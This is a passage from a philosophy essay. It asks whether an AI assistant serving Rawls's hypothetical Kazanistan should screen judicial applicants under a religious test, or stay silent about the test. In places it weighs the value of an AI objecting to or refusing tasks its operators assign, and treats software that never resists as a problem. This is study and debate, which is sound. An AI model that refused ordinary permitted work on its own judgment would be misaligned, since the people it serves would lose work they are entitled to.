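Attribution helps least with the screening, because the assistant has removed eleven candidates even if it writes at the top of its list that the constitution requires this.

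Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten respondents called it common. Kazeev and Phan argue that when an AI system helps people adapt to their country's hiring practices, it becomes a tool for reproducing those practices.

In Kazeev and Phan's example, *wasta* gets round the public rules, but Kazanistan's religious test is itself a public rule. Kazeev and Phan want every AI system to meet a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mainly mean respect for rules that officials apply predictably and impersonally, and Kazanistan could apply its test to every candidate in that way. Kazeev and Phan add that a system need not carry out every lawful request, and they treat unjust statutes as a separate problem.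 *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which argues for building AI systems that follow the law, lists as an open question whether those systems should give effect to unjust or oppressive laws.

The assistant's help may make no difference on this particular afternoon, since the clerk could sort sixty applications himself in half an hour. But a clerk can hesitate, complain to his supervisor or ask for another task, and a ministry that relies on clerks has to put up with some of this. If software does all the sorting without ever objecting, the ministry no longer has to persuade anyone to do it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* similarly warns that AI systems which never resist the law could create problems of their own.

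Refusing to screen is compatible with toleration, because toleration does not require anyone to help. A pacifist can accept that her country has an army and still not enlist. But if the company cut off the whole ministry until the rule changed, it would be imposing a sanction. A company is not a people, but one that wants to follow Rawls's example should avoid doing this.

The supervisor might then ask the assistant to screen applicants for a translator's job in the same way. Kazanistan's law does not bar Christians from that job, and Rawls imagines that its minorities do not suffer "arbitrary discrimination". An assistant that screened applicants for judgeships out of respect for local law would have no such law to cite for translators. If it had only learned that Kazanistan prefers Muslims in legal posts, it might screen would-be translators too, and so apply the restriction more widely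 than the government does.

### Answering from inside

Rawls's model fits the company better than the assistant. A company based in a liberal country can consider Kazanistan's institutions unjust and still sell its product there without using it as leverage. It can state its objections openly and refuse to help any government violate human rights.

The comparison fails because Norway and an AI assistant talk to different people. When Norway tolerates Kazanistan, its ministers deal with Kazanistan's ministers, not with the Christian lawyer whom the rule excludes. An assistant deals with her directly. If it keeps quiet about its objections, it withholds them from her, whereas Norway can limit its tact to her government.

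On Rawls's account, toleration also doesn't silence anyone. A Norwegian foreign minister may avoid the subject of judges at a state dinner, but a newspaper in Oslo can still attack the religious test the next morning. But if a company tells its assistant to avoid the subject, every copy of the assistant avoids it. The lawyer may still hear from other critics, though a decent government may censor some of them.

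Tan's distinction between institutions and the people who act within them is useful here, though he did not apply it to AI. An assistant that a few of Kazanistan's lawyers consult alongside their textbooks is one more source in the debate. If the schools, courts and ministries all come to depend on it, it is closer to being an institution, and its omissions matter much more.

Tan also reads Rawls as asking liberal peoples not to take sides in a decent society's internal disputes. Norway can usually stay neutral by doing nothing. An assistant cannot, because refusing to draft the clerk's petition also affects the dispute. It can come closest to staying out by helping both sides equally, drafting a petition against the religious test for the clerk and one in favour of it for his Muslim colleague. A print shop that accepts leaflets from every party does much the same, and its owner may have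 strong opinions about the leaflets without needing to share them with customers.

It is also unclear what recognition would mean for an assistant. Liberal peoples recognise Kazanistan by giving it equal standing in a society they also belong to. An assistant has no such standing to give. It can describe Kazanistan's judges as judges and avoid contempt, which is ordinary courtesy.

The toleration model fits worst if Kazanistan builds the assistant itself. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes systems whose principles a political community would write for itself, drawing on its own history and politics. No outsider would be involved in such a system, so nobody would be tolerating Kazanistan. The assistant would be more like Kazanistan's own officials, who have to defend the law and answer dissenters. By that standard it could defend the religious test to the lawyer, but it could not refuse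 to discuss the test or dismiss her by saying that Christians don't understand such matters.

Gabriel expects that people choosing fair principles for AI would choose different ones for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system with a public function. This is hard to apply in the clerk's case, because the same software helps him as a citizen in the morning and helps choose the country's judges in the afternoon.

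### Why deference might amount to endorsement

Kazeev and Phan come close to saying that deference is always endorsement. One of their examples is physical punishment of children. They cite estimates that around 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In their view, an AI system that represents this opinion where it is locally dominant "endorses a practice the same labs publicly disavow", even if it only accommodates carers who hold the opinion. They see no neutral option between enforcing such norms and overriding them.

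Their argument applies more strongly to an assistant than to a guidebook. A guidebook's readers know that its author might be wrong or foreign. An assistant answers the lawyer's own question in her own language, and sounds as if it knows the answer. It also gives similar answers to many other people, so if it treats the religious test as normal, it may help make the test seem normal.

The assistant can do this without saying anything in the test's favour. Suppose the lawyer has practised for twenty years and asks what she might do next. The assistant would suggest becoming a judge to a German lawyer with the same record. It sensibly leaves that off her list and suggests teaching or a partnership. If it does not mention why the option is missing, it treats her exclusion as an ordinary fact about the job market. A human careers adviser in Kazanistan might do the same, but the lawyer could see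 from his face whether he regretted her exclusion.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that this kind of reticence has practical effects. It compares advice from language models with advice from online communities, and concludes that people in clearly harmful situations may need permission to act, which the communities give and the models withhold. The lawyer is not in danger, so the finding applies to her only loosely. Still, if she is deciding whether to start a campaign, an adviser who will not say that she has a case may discourage her.

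Models may also give dissenters the least help when they need it most. In a qualitative reading of examples, *Whose Norms?* reports that models mainly relaxed a cultural norm when little was at stake, when the preference was mutual, or when the user's reason was comfort, autonomy or practicality. They kept to the norm more often in situations involving respect, family obligation, ritual or status. The religious test is about status, so a model that behaved this way might side with the majority on the question that matters most to the lawyer.

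The argument works well against an assistant that changes its verdict to suit the country, fairly well against one that stays silent, and less well against one that reports who holds the norm. Kazeev and Phan group together several things an accommodating system might do. Telling a father how hard to smack his son would support the practice, but telling him that many of his neighbours smack their children and that the World Health Organization considers it harmful would not, though both answers take account of where he lives.

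Their own minimum standard allows AI systems to adapt to local values when no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly right and neither side requires inaccuracy, incompetence, dishonesty or lawbreaking. Whether judges should share the majority's religion seems to meet these conditions. Kazanistan's religious test arguably gives it worse judges by excluding able Christians, which is a matter of competence, but the test would be unjust by liberal principles even if the Muslim judges were excellent. The standard does not include equal citizenship, so anyone who wants an assistant to treat the test as wrong has to add it.

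### Why it might not

The reply to Kazeev and Phan is that an assistant can defer to a norm without approving of it, provided it says whose norm it is, criticises it when a user asks, and refuses to help violate human rights.

*NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a way to meet the condition about attribution. It presents a research system that generates statements of cultural norms to guide a language model's advice. The paper warns that such statements can make a country look uniform, present a common practice as an obligation, or perpetuate discrimination. It recommends presenting norms as expectations that hold in a particular context, and letting users contest them or decline advice based on them. The lawyer could then tell the assistant that she does not accept the usual view of who should be a judge, and it would stop advising her as if she did.

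Some philosophers would deny that an assistant can endorse anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) presents the argument that assertion is intentional speech, so a system without real intentions asserts nothing. The paper does not treat this argument as decisive. It quotes the reply that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it is hard to see why the same announcement is not one when a computer makes it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer an intermediate category they call proto-assertion.

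The lawyer has little reason to care which of them is right. If the assistant tells her that judges ought to be Muslims, the company is responsible for publishing that opinion to her, even if the software has no opinions. An airport is likewise responsible when its loudspeaker announces the wrong gate.

The condition about criticism has a weakness, because a user has to know that she can ask for criticism. The lawyer probably will, but a schoolgirl in Kazanistan who has never met a Christian judge may ask how judges get their jobs, read an accurate answer, and never wonder whether the system could be different. An assistant could add a sentence saying that some people in Kazanistan and abroad object to the rule about who can be a judge. Adding such a sentence to every answer about every country's laws would be tiresome, so developers would still have to decide which rules deserve one.

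Even Rawls's short list of human rights leaves some doubt about whether the screening is permissible. It includes Article 7 of the Universal Declaration, which entitles everyone to equal protection of the law "without any discrimination". Read broadly, the article would prohibit the religious test, so Rawls presumably takes it to cover how courts treat the people who come before them, not who may serve as a judge. A company that adopted his list would also have to adopt that reading or refuse to screen the applicants.

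Gabriel adds that human rights doctrine mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what the doctrine requires of an artificial agent. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* treats respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. An assistant could therefore stay within the human rights limit and still be wrong to sort the applications.

These conditions answer the charge of endorsement for the clerk's questions and his petition, where the assistant's help consists of words. They are a much weaker answer for the screening, because carefully explaining whose norm it is does not reinstate anyone's rejected application. A company that wants to justify the screening has to argue that helping with it is right, or at least harmless, and toleration supports neither claim.

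Kazanistan's government could also make the conditions impossible to meet. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require an assistant to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. They think companies can obey the first kind if they read the law as narrowly as possible and tell users what the law has affected, which OpenAI also requires. Where the law forbids even that notice, they suggest that companies publish a general description of the legal limits in each country. An assistant that told the lawyer it could not discuss criticism of the constitution would withhold an objection but let her know that one existed.

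A law requiring every assistant to call the religious test just would be different. Kazeev and Phan would let a model decline to discuss the subject wherever the law permits silence, but this law would not permit it. A company that thought the test unjust would have to publish an endorsement it did not believe or leave the country. If it left, the clerk and the lawyer would lose the assistant's help with their petitions.
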